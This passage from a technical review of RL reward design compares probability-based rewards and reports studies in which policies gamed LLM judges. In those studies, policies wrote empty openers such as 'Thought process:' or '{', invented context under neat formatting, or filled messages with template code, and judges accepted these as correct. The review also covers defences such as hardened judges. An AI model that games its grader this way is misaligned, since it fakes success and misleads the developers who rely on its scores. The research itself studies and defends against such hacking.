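| Qwen3-8B | VeriFree | 67.2% | 38.0% | 57.6% |

VeriFree roughly matches or slightly beats the model grader on the two general benchmarks. Its mathematics results are less consistent. It is behind with the smallest policy, and more than half of its lead with the 4-billion-parameter policy comes from GSM8K, where the policy trained with the grader scored slightly below the untrained model. The grader baseline also penalised answers that were unboxed or differed in length from the reference, so the grader is not the only difference between the runs.

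Like exact matching, VeriFree can penalize a correct answer written in a different form from the reference. If the reference is "524288", reasoning that leads to 2^19 is correct but may give that string a low probability. As Gupta and Joshi put it, the method trades the false positives of model graders for the false negatives of exact match. Zhou and colleagues found that adding equivalent reference answers improved results slightly. They also limited training to answers of fewer than seven tokens, because the probability of an exact string shrinks as the string gets longer.

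*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) addresses the length problem by averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.0063. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, but the average moves only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that easily guessed answers earn less. It also drops problems on which all the responses score about the same. Replacing the average with the product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%.

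Averaging can give a wrong numerical answer most of the reward. Suppose the policy's reasoning leads to 524287, the reference answer is 524288, and the model splits numbers into single digits. The first five digits of the reference answer are then very likely and only the last is unlikely, so the average, which is the reward before RLPR's subtraction, is about 5/6. The product would be close to zero. Yu and colleagues regard such partial credit as useful, arguing that 199 is a better answer than 1 when the reference is 200. In a counting problem, however, it again rewards an off-by-one error, though the problem is milder here because the correct answer still scores higher.

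When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 77,000 non-mathematical questions, RLPR averaged 53.6% over seven benchmarks. Rule-based rewards averaged 52.6%, a policy trained with general-verifier 52.0% and VeriFree 49.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B, RLPR had a larger lead over rule-based rewards, at 42.3% to 38.5%. Yu and colleagues also had people label responses to 100 questions and measured how well each reward ranked correct responses above wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On general questions, the rule-based checker scored 0.61, general-verifier 0.69 and RLPR's reward about 0.90. On mathematics, the rules already scored 0.95, which left little room for improvement.

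The absolute scores in these papers are not comparable. General-Reasoner-7B, the published model trained with general-verifier, scores 23.5% on the Minerva mathematics test in Zhou and colleagues' paper and 51.7% in Yu and colleagues'. Zhou and colleagues graded answers with Math-Verify, while Yu and colleagues used language models, including GPT-4.1. Sampling settings also differed, but the 28-point gap shows how much the choice of test grader can matter, even when training uses no grader.

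*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent comparison. On MATH and DeepScaleR, all the probability-based rewards performed similarly and slightly better than binary ones. On long answers such as proofs, VeriFree's reward stopped working because the probability of reproducing the reference answer exactly was almost zero. Using the logarithm of the probability kept training going, but the policies wrote very little reasoning and did no better than models trained directly on the reference answers. Probability rewards therefore do not yet extend reasoning training to proofs.

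Long reasoning makes probability-based rewards less useful, even when the answer is short. Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, measured the reference answer's probability after reasoning of different lengths. As the reasoning got longer, the rewards for correct and incorrect attempts moved closer together and varied less within each group, which leaves GRPO with little difference to learn from. Yu and colleagues had found almost no correlation between reward and length, but they capped responses at 3,072 tokens, and a reward can stop separating correct from incorrect attempts even if its average stays the same. Kao and colleagues chose training problems that were less prone to the effect and penalised needless length. Their method beat RLPR on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0 points.

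None of these methods protects against a wrong reference answer. A checker with a wrong reference answer rewards the policy only when it produces that answer. VeriFree's second term, however, trains the policy to write the wrong answer after every attempt, and the training is stronger when the policy already assigns that answer a higher probability.

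## LLM judges that accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a judge with 72 billion parameters failed, even though it was much larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter grader that Huang and colleagues' policy exploited. In this run, the policy learned to write only the opening words of a solution, and the judge marked most of these responses correct.

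### A policy that stopped after the first line

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, which Su and colleagues had also used to train policies. They sampled four responses to each of 30,000 web-sourced questions from WebInstructSub, giving the judge about 120,000 responses to grade. They trained with REINFORCE, which predates GRPO and does not compare responses to the same problem, so the failure does not depend on GRPO's group comparison.

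During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy moved sharply away from its starting model despite a penalty for doing so. After training, the researchers gave it 5,000 new questions from the same collection. It answered 94.3% of them with "Thought Process:" alone and another 3.0% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." These and eleven similar phrases made up 99.2% of its responses. The judge accepted about 90% of the responses, so a developer who saw only the reward would have thought the policy was solving nine questions in ten.

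A policy wouldn't normally write a lone bracket, but many ordinary solutions begin with a phrase such as "Thought process:". The policy only had to learn to stop after that phrase, which may explain why it found this weakness in a single pass through the questions.

### Ten empty responses

To find out how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues gave twelve judges ten responses that contain no answer. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They tried every response on about 18,000 problems from five test sets. Three of the sets are mathematical, and the other two are NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, and Su and colleagues' exam questions from many subjects.

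The prompt for general-purpose judges contained the question, the response (under the heading "Solution Process") and the reference answer. Its instructions were to output only YES or NO, and to choose NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Judges fine-tuned for grading received their usual prompts. The table shows each judge's average acceptance rate across the ten empty responses. The last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any one test set.

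| Judge | Many subjects | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (fine-tuned) | 19.6% | 16.1% | 8.5% | 23.4% | 3.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
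| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier (fine-tuned) | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Su et al.'s 7B judge (fine-tuned) | 0.1% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.5% |

All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. The open general-purpose models did worst, apart from Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama3-8B was nearly as easy to fool as the 70-billion-parameter version. A model with a low average can still fail often on a particular input. On AIME problems, general-verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time but "Solution" only 0.1% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet's highest acceptance rate was for a blank space on MATH.

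Many studies use GPT-4o as the trusted grader, but it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer on 53.6% of GSM8K problems. Its errors depend on the prompt, however. Huang and colleagues asked it to explain its comparison before scoring, and the oracle reward from GPT-4o fell steeply as the policy's answers degenerated, so it evidently rejected many of the meaningless answers.

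### Judge size, reasoning and the question

Among the Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest empty responses. The rate was much higher at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low again at 7 and 14 billion, and highest among the largest models. But the smallest model was useless as a judge, because its verdicts on ordinary responses agreed with GPT-4o's barely more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.10). Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend medium-sized judges. That advice may apply only to Qwen2.5, because Llama3-8B, also medium-sized, accepted 76.9% of the empty responses.

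Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models may accept such responses because they solve the problem themselves. Given the subset problem and the response "Thought process:", such a judge would calculate that 2^19 is 524,288, match this to the reference answer and output YES, even though the response contains no answer. The researchers occasionally saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this. To test the explanation, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve.

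In a separate experiment, they asked judges to reason before giving a verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. The table compares both changes with the standard prompt, again averaged over the ten empty responses.

| Test set | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and vote | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and vote | 7B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many subjects | 51.4% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 34.6% | 0.2% |
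| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 34.5% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 23.9% | 2.3% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 81.0% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 38.1% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 66.8% | 50.9% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 40.4% | 1.9% |

Reasoning and voting helped the 72-billion-parameter judge on average but made it slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH. The 7-billion-parameter judge got worse on every test set, most of all on GSM8K. With the same methods, Llama3-8B's false-positive rate on AIME fell from 82.0% to about 8%, while Llama3-70B's rate on GSM8K rose from 83.4% to 96.7%.

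Majority voting can make a judge's errors more frequent as well as less. With five independent verdicts, a judge that accepts an empty response 30% of the time would accept it 16% of the time by majority vote, but one that accepts it 70% of the time would accept it 84% of the time. The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so its results don't separate their effects.

The results with reasoning fit the idea that judges solve the problem themselves. Among the mathematical sets, both Qwen judges accepted empty responses most often on GSM8K, less often on MATH and least often on AIME, so acceptance fell as the problems got harder. But the idea doesn't explain why Llama3-70B, under the standard prompt, accepted more empty responses on AIME than on the much easier GSM8K. Claude 4 Sonnet did the same, although the researchers had seen it solving problems itself.

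Removing the question worked far better on mathematics. It reduced the larger judge's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero, but on NaturalReasoning the same judge still accepted half of the empty responses. A judge also needs the question to recognise some correct answers, such as 90° for 0.5π. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the question in mathematics but advise caution elsewhere.

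Even in mathematics, leaving out the question does not reliably prevent this error. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 471 problems with a different prompt that also omits the question, and the model accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of them. With Zhao and colleagues' prompt, the same model had accepted that phrase on at most 12.1% of the problems in any test set. The rest of the prompt's wording evidently matters too, though the problems also differed.

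### Why Qwen2.5-72B passed an earlier test

Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the meaningless answers in Huang and colleagues' test, which differs from Zhao and colleagues' in several ways.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Heading above the response | "Solution Process" | "Extracted Answer" |
| Instruction to reject | Unclear, incomplete or ambiguous solutions | Nonsensical answers, such as random strings |
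| Output | Only YES or NO | Reasoning, then 1 or 0 in a box |
| Reasoning openers among the responses | Yes | No |
| Average accepted by Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 1.2% |

The missing question probably explains most of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, Qwen2.5-72B accepted punctuation marks on none of the GSM8K problems and on 1.7% to 6.8% of the MATH problems, which is much closer to the 0.4% that Huang and colleagues measured for single symbols.

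The heading may matter too. A solution process can naturally begin with "Thought process:", so a judge could treat the response as a solution that has been cut off. Under the heading "Extracted Answer", the same words are clearly not an answer. The difference in the responses themselves is a weaker explanation, because Qwen2.5-72B accepted a single colon as the response on 90.8% of GSM8K problems when the prompt included the question.

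Huang and colleagues' averages can also make a judge look safer than it is. For each problem, they picked one symbol at random from a small group, and Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of these. When Lyu and colleagues used the same prompt to test the opening bracket "{" by itself, this judge accepted it 69% of the time. Across judges, the rate for a single string differed from its group's average by up to 67 percentage points.

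### Newer judges

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tried the same ten empty responses on several later models. They counted a judge as failing on a problem if at least one of the ten fooled it, which gives higher figures than averaging over the ten. Qwen3-30B, from 2025, failed on 98.3% of GSM8K problems and on 79% to 83% of the problems in three other test sets. Llama-3.3-70B's failure rate ranged from 32.7% on AIME to 98.7% on GSM8K, and the small Gemma 3 model's ranged from 41.6% to 92.2%.

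The results for judges fine-tuned for grading are much less consistent. Li and colleagues found that none of the ten responses fooled general-verifier on any MATH problem, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of them. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues took the verdict from the first word of a judge's output, while general-verifier normally writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A published acceptance rate therefore depends on the prompt and how the verdict is read, as well as on the judge.

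The most recent results come from Lyu and colleagues, who tested two models released in 2026 on the 471 problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of them, "True" on 0.4%, and none of the other 12 strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on only 3.2% but accepted "{" on 84.7%. Both models were given the prompt without the question, so their rates could be higher with it. The two models come from the same company and year, but only one has a serious weakness, which shows why a developer has to test each judge separately.

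A weakness of this size does not necessarily ruin a training run, because the judge can reward the string only if the policy writes it. Lyu and colleagues found that only 19 of 174,760 responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct belonged to any of the 14 kinds of meaningless answer they studied.

### Training a judge to reject empty openings

A developer who finds such a weakness could add a rule that rejects the string before the judge sees it. Lyu and colleagues tested this with small policies that they had first fine-tuned to write meaningless answers occasionally. In each of four training runs, a rule blocked one kind of meaningless answer, and the policy exploited another. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the kind that the policy had exploited first when there was no rule. Exploitation then began only 10 and 20 steps later than it had without the rule.

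Many strings beyond the ten that Zhao and colleagues tested also fool LLM judges, and a broader filter does not catch them all. Li and colleagues discarded every string that contained special symbols, labels or words such as a verdict. The remaining strings fooled Omni-Judge on only 1.4% of problems, down from 30.4% before filtering. But they still fooled Qwen3-30B on 94.5% of problems, down from 98.3%, because ordinary text fooled it as well.

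Hardening changes the judge instead. It means retraining a judge on responses that fooled it or resemble those that did, labelled as wrong. Zhao and colleagues built their hardened judges, called Master-RM, as follows:

1. They started with Su and colleagues' 160,000 training examples for judges. Each consists of a question, a reference answer, a response from Qwen2.5-7B, and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B.
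2. They picked 20,000 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical one announces that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations.
4. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, since none of them gives a final answer, and checked that none matched the ten responses in the test.
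5. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the combined 180,000 examples.

Master-RM outputs only a verdict, like xVerify, the grader that remained reliable in Huang and colleagues' training run. Training on 20,000 extra rejections could make Master-RM too strict with correct responses, so the table compares its resistance to the ten empty responses with its ordinary accuracy. Human agreement is measured by kappa on 500 responses. VerifyBench and its harder version are public tests for judges, with labels checked by humans.

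| Judge | Empty responses accepted | Agreement with humans | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 0.80 | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Su et al.'s 7B judge | 1.1% | 0.91 | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 0.90 | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 0.87 | 95.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 0.88 | 94.3% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 0.90 | 94.2% | 84.3% |

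The smaller Master-RM accepted any given empty response at most 2.9% of the time, and the larger one at most 5.4%. Hardening did not noticeably reduce their ordinary accuracy. Math-Verify scored only 67.0% on VerifyBench and 76.0% on the harder version.

Most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B came without the 20,000 added sentences. Su and colleagues' judge, which started from the same model and trained on the same 160,000 examples without those sentences, accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses. Its prompt also differed from the general-purpose one, which may explain part of the improvement. The added sentences mainly helped with open-ended questions. On NaturalReasoning, they reduced the acceptance rate for "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%, and for a blank space from 11.5% to 0.1%.

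Li and colleagues then tested a published 7-billion-parameter Master-RM with their much larger collection of strings. At least one string fooled it on 9.6% of MATH problems and 8.9% of GSM8K problems, even though the original ten fooled it on none. They also attached the strings to the end of a wrong solution, which is closer to what a policy would normally write. In that test, the strings never fooled Master-RM but fooled Omni-Judge on 58.1% of problems.

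### Variety matters more than number

Li and colleagues trained three judges of their own to be harder to fool, using 10,000 examples for each. Half showed correct answers in untidy formats, labelled YES. The other half, labelled NO, contained strings that had fooled judges, realistic wrong answers, and the same strings inside plausible solutions. They then tested each judge with strings from other model families. The share of problems on which at least one string fooled the judge fell from 98.3% to 0.4% for Qwen3-30B, but rose slightly for Omni-Judge, from 30.4% to 32.3%.

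The strings in Omni-Judge's training examples were too similar. Li and colleagues sorted them into nine kinds and found that two kinds made up most of the collection. Training the judge on all nine kinds equally often reduced its failure rate to 10.0%, and training it on ten strings that covered the nine kinds reduced the rate to 4.0%. When the ten strings were instead those that had fooled models on the most problems, the hardened judge's failure rate was 98.2%, far worse than without hardening.

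Adding more strings could also make a judge worse. With 50 strings, 41 of them from two kinds, Omni-Judge failed on 99.9% of problems. Su and colleagues' judge failed on 1% or fewer whether it trained on 5 strings or 50. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the exact figures are uncertain. They are still a good reason to test a hardened judge on strings unlike those it trained on.

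### Training against a hardened judge

In training, the policy chooses what to write, so tests on stored strings cannot show by themselves whether a judge will resist exploitation. Li and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct using the original and the hardened Qwen3-30B as judges. Each run used GRPO for 500 steps, with four problems per step and four solutions per problem, for a total of 8,000 responses. They ran each judge with ten random seeds on MATH and ten on GSM8K.

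They counted a run as a false-positive collapse if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses. This is a low bar, since 200 is 2.5% of the total.

| Problems | Judge | Collapsed runs | Wrong responses accepted, mean | Wrong responses accepted, median | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 5 of 10 | 655 | 168 | 52.5% |
| MATH | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 42 | 40 | 87.9% |
| GSM8K | Original | 3 of 10 | 665 | 86 | 78.6% |
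| GSM8K | Hardened | 0 of 10 | 27 | 17 | 96.7% |

The original judge's means are much higher than its medians because it accepted far more wrong responses in a few runs than in the rest. In the worst run, on GSM8K, it accepted 5,629 wrong responses out of 8,000. The differences between the judges are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002 on MATH and 0.0006 on GSM8K).

Empty responses made up 88% of the policy's wrong responses that the original judge accepted. Hardening the judge reduced the number of empty responses it accepted from 11,594 to 74 across the two sets of problems. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to the judge generalising from the strings it trained on, since the policy had found the empty response independently.

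The policies trained with the hardened judge also gave more correct answers, 19.0% versus 15.4% on MATH and 12.8% versus 6.2% on GSM8K. These figures are rough, because the correctness check mainly looks for the reference answer anywhere in the response. If the answer is 2, almost any solution will contain it. On MATH, the hardened judge's precision and number of wrong acceptances imply that it accepted about 350 responses per run, while the check counted about 1,500 as correct. Either the check was far too lenient or the judge rejected many correct answers. The main result is more reliable, because an empty response cannot contain the reference answer by accident.

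### Failures that hardening did not prevent

Two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge still ended with responses averaging fewer than 30 words, compared with five of ten with the original judge. One of the GSM8K runs ended with empty responses, although the judge no longer rewarded many of them. Such a policy may not recover, because GRPO provides no training signal on a problem when the judge rejects all four responses.

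Li and colleagues also collected 3,954 new strings. On 10.3% of problems, at least one of them fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B. The version of Omni-Judge trained on all nine kinds equally often failed on 12.3%, up from 10.0%. These figures overstate the immediate danger to a training run, because a policy would have to find the right string among thousands for a particular problem. But they show that the 0.4% measured on the first collection was too optimistic.

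The training test covers only a narrow range of conditions. A policy with 0.5 billion parameters solves few MATH problems, so exploiting the judge can raise its reward considerably. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 wrong acceptances, all below the threshold for a collapse. Li and colleagues also tried Omni-Judge in training, but the policy never found its weaknesses, even when the judge had not been hardened. The evidence that varied training strings help therefore comes only from tests with stored responses.

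Replacing the judge with general-verifier was worse than keeping the original Qwen3-30B. All five runs collapsed, and about half of the responses in each were wrong but accepted. When a solution was cut off or gave no answer, general-verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved it, much like the judges that Zhao and colleagues suspected of solving the problem themselves. Huang and colleagues had seen no hacking with the same grader, but their policy was far stronger, and Math-Verify graded every response first. Li and colleagues' test with stored strings had not revealed the weakness either, because general-verifier had failed on at most 3.8% of the problems in any test set.

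## Wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted because of their formatting

A policy can also learn to write wrong answers under neat headings. These are harder to spot than the response "Thought process:", which plainly contains no answer. The best-documented cases come from general-knowledge questions, phone assistants, medicine and science. None is mathematical, but the graders are LLM judges like those used in mathematics, and most of the policies were trained with GRPO.

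### One run out of sixteen

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Jinyan Su (2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o accepted wrong answers because of their formatting. Su's team wanted models to decline unanswerable questions without getting worse at mathematics or general knowledge. They trained each of four models with four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in total. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer, using a prompt from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. A response earned a reward of 1 if GPT-4o judged it correct and 0 otherwise.

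Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA. The share of its HotpotQA answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from about 30% to about 95%. On SimpleQA, the share stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. GPT-4o graded the tests as well as the training, so a response style that got wrong answers accepted would raise all of these scores, even on SimpleQA, which the policy had never trained on. The rise could therefore look like a huge gain in general knowledge.

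Su's closer analysis uses a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions from the end of training. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the answers, compared with 95% in the training curves. Su does not explain the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but even the lower figure is about six times the starting level.

### Three checks on the judge

Su first searched each response for the reference answer or its significant words.

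| Policy | Contained the reference answer | GPT-4o accepted | Accepted answers that lacked the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

GPT-4o accepted 47 of the suspect policy's 150 responses, and 40 of those 47 lacked the reference answer. Only 10 of the 150 responses (6.7%) contained it, compared with 12 before training, so the policy had learned no new facts that this test could detect. Word matching can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, and it can find the right words in a response that reaches a different conclusion, but neither error is likely to explain a gap this large. The policy's responses had also become much longer, which makes accidental matches more likely, so 6.7% may be too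 high.

In five runs on the same responses, the same judge accepted between 32.0% and 34.0% of the SimpleQA answers each time, and 95% to 97% of individual answers received the same verdict in every run. The wrong acceptances were therefore not random, and a majority vote would have removed few of them. But repeated runs cannot show that the verdicts are wrong, because a perfect judge would be just as consistent.

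Su then looked for what was influencing the judge. The policy had begun to use headings, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. Su asked GPT-4o, and later GPT-5, to add structure to several policies' responses without changing the answers, then had GPT-4o grade the results.

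| Policy | Test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

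Reformatting raised the ordinary policies' scores by 7 to 17 points. Su concludes that structured formatting biases GPT-4o, and that the suspect policy gained little because it already wrote in the style the judge favoured. Three of the suspect policy's four results fit that explanation, but GPT-4o's reformatting raised its SimpleQA score by 10 points, almost as much as it raised the ordinary policies' scores.

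The test also depends on the reformatting model not changing the answers. GPT-4o and GPT-5 can answer many factual questions that a 4-billion-parameter model can't, so either could have corrected an answer while reformatting it. Su does not report comparing the reformatted responses with the reference answers, which would have shown whether this happened. Adding the headings with a program would avoid the problem.

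Other evidence suggests that GPT-4o has no strong general preference for formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. Four judges strongly preferred the formatted version. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time in a small subsample, close to the 57% average for two human annotators. Choosing between two responses is a different task from checking one against a reference, so this result and Su's can both be right. Still, the invented context in Su's run, which is content and not formatting, may be a large part of why GPT-4o accepted the wrong answers.

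All three checks are easier in mathematics, because a rule-based checker can test whether the responses a judge accepted contain the reference answer and whether reformatting changed the final answer.

### What the new judge prompt proves

After this run, Su's team replaced the judge's prompt. The old prompt was long, with worked examples and detailed rules about typos, hedging and numerical tolerance. The new one has five lines and tells the judge to check only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. Su reports training many more models since then without seeing the problem again.

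That is weak evidence for the new prompt, because the old one rarely failed either. Twelve of the 16 original runs used GPT-4o's verdicts as rewards, and one of those 12 failed. If each run had a 1 in 12 chance of failing, the old prompt would get through 20 runs without a failure 18% of the time, and through 35 runs just under 5% of the time. Su doesn't give the number of later runs, and the team did not repeat the failed run with the old judge. The switch also changed the sampling temperature and the output limit, so even a proven improvement might not be due to the prompt alone.

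An easier test would be to show the new judge the 40 wrongly accepted answers. If it rejected them, it would at least resist that style. The team also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, as it did the old one, so a policy that fooled the judge would again score well on both. A small rise in score from fooling the judge would be much harder to notice than a jump to 95%.

### Template code in place of an answer

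Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report an exploit in *Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. A grading program compares each action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a list of required actions. It requires an exact match for details such as an email's identifier and uses an LLM judge to assess free text. In search tasks, the only action it grades is the agent's final message to the user, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the judge.

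When the researchers used this grader as a reward, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex strings of code. In one task, it had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. It wrote a heading for the answer and then a long chain of template commands for counting events, but never named anyone. The judge accepted the message. Adding a check on message style, the same for every task, stopped the exploit. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the same software, also reported the episode.

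Neither paper reports how often the exploit worked or how long training continued after the repair. The style check is broader than a ban on one string, so it may be harder to exploit. But a language model still makes the judgment, and a policy could learn to fool it too.

Froger and colleagues also compared their combined grader with a single LLM judge that received all the actions and criteria at once. On 450 runs labelled by people, the combined grader had 99% precision and 95% recall, while the single judge had 53% precision and 83% recall. These were ordinary runs, not attempts to fool the grader, but the results support giving exact comparisons to a program and only the remaining text to a judge. The same reasoning supports using Math-Verify before an LLM judge in mathematics.

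### Judges that misread a criterion

Rubric grading offers more controlled evidence. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, and the reward is the weighted share of those criteria that the judge considers met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as a reference panel.

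Every 25 steps, they picked out the criteria that the training judge had not credited at the previous checkpoint but now did. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Medical, new credits that were wrong | Science, new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

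By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the credit the policy was newly earning was undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to small policies. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

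The panel's members agreed only imperfectly with human experts, with macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched them at 80, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored only a little lower, at 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Either this small difference in ordinary accuracy led to a large difference in training, or the better models share errors that comparison with the panel could not reveal. The HealthBench results favour the first explanation, although another language model graded those too. Each run used only one random seed.

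Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly credited a response with meeting a criterion. In 36%, the response met only part of the criterion, such as one of two required conditions. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response only implied or left unsupported, such as a recommendation without the required reason. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The proportions were almost the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. In mathematics, general-verifier made the second kind of mistake when it supplied a missing answer and then approved it.

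They also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. A shrinking difference means the policy has learned to write such responses unprompted. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's reward kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

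In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the rubric less predictable by removing a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. They graded every response to a question on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO could still compare the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the trained policies on new questions. Without dropout, Qwen3-8B's score on science questions fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600, compared with a final score near 53% with dropout. The method slowed the decline, but keeping the checkpoint from step 200 would have preserved more of the score. It has no equivalent in mathematics when the final answer is the only criterion.

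### Criteria that reward the wrong thing

A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse responses if the criteria omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of questions when it graded by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared the responses without the rubric.

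About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and clear wording, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy could therefore raise its reward by adding material, and its average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a seven-point scale, the panel's ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

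The instructions for the comparison without the rubric were not neutral either. They told the panel to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate response, which may explain some of the preference for the original model. But the responses did contain more incorrect claims as training went on, so the decline did not only reflect the panel's preferences.

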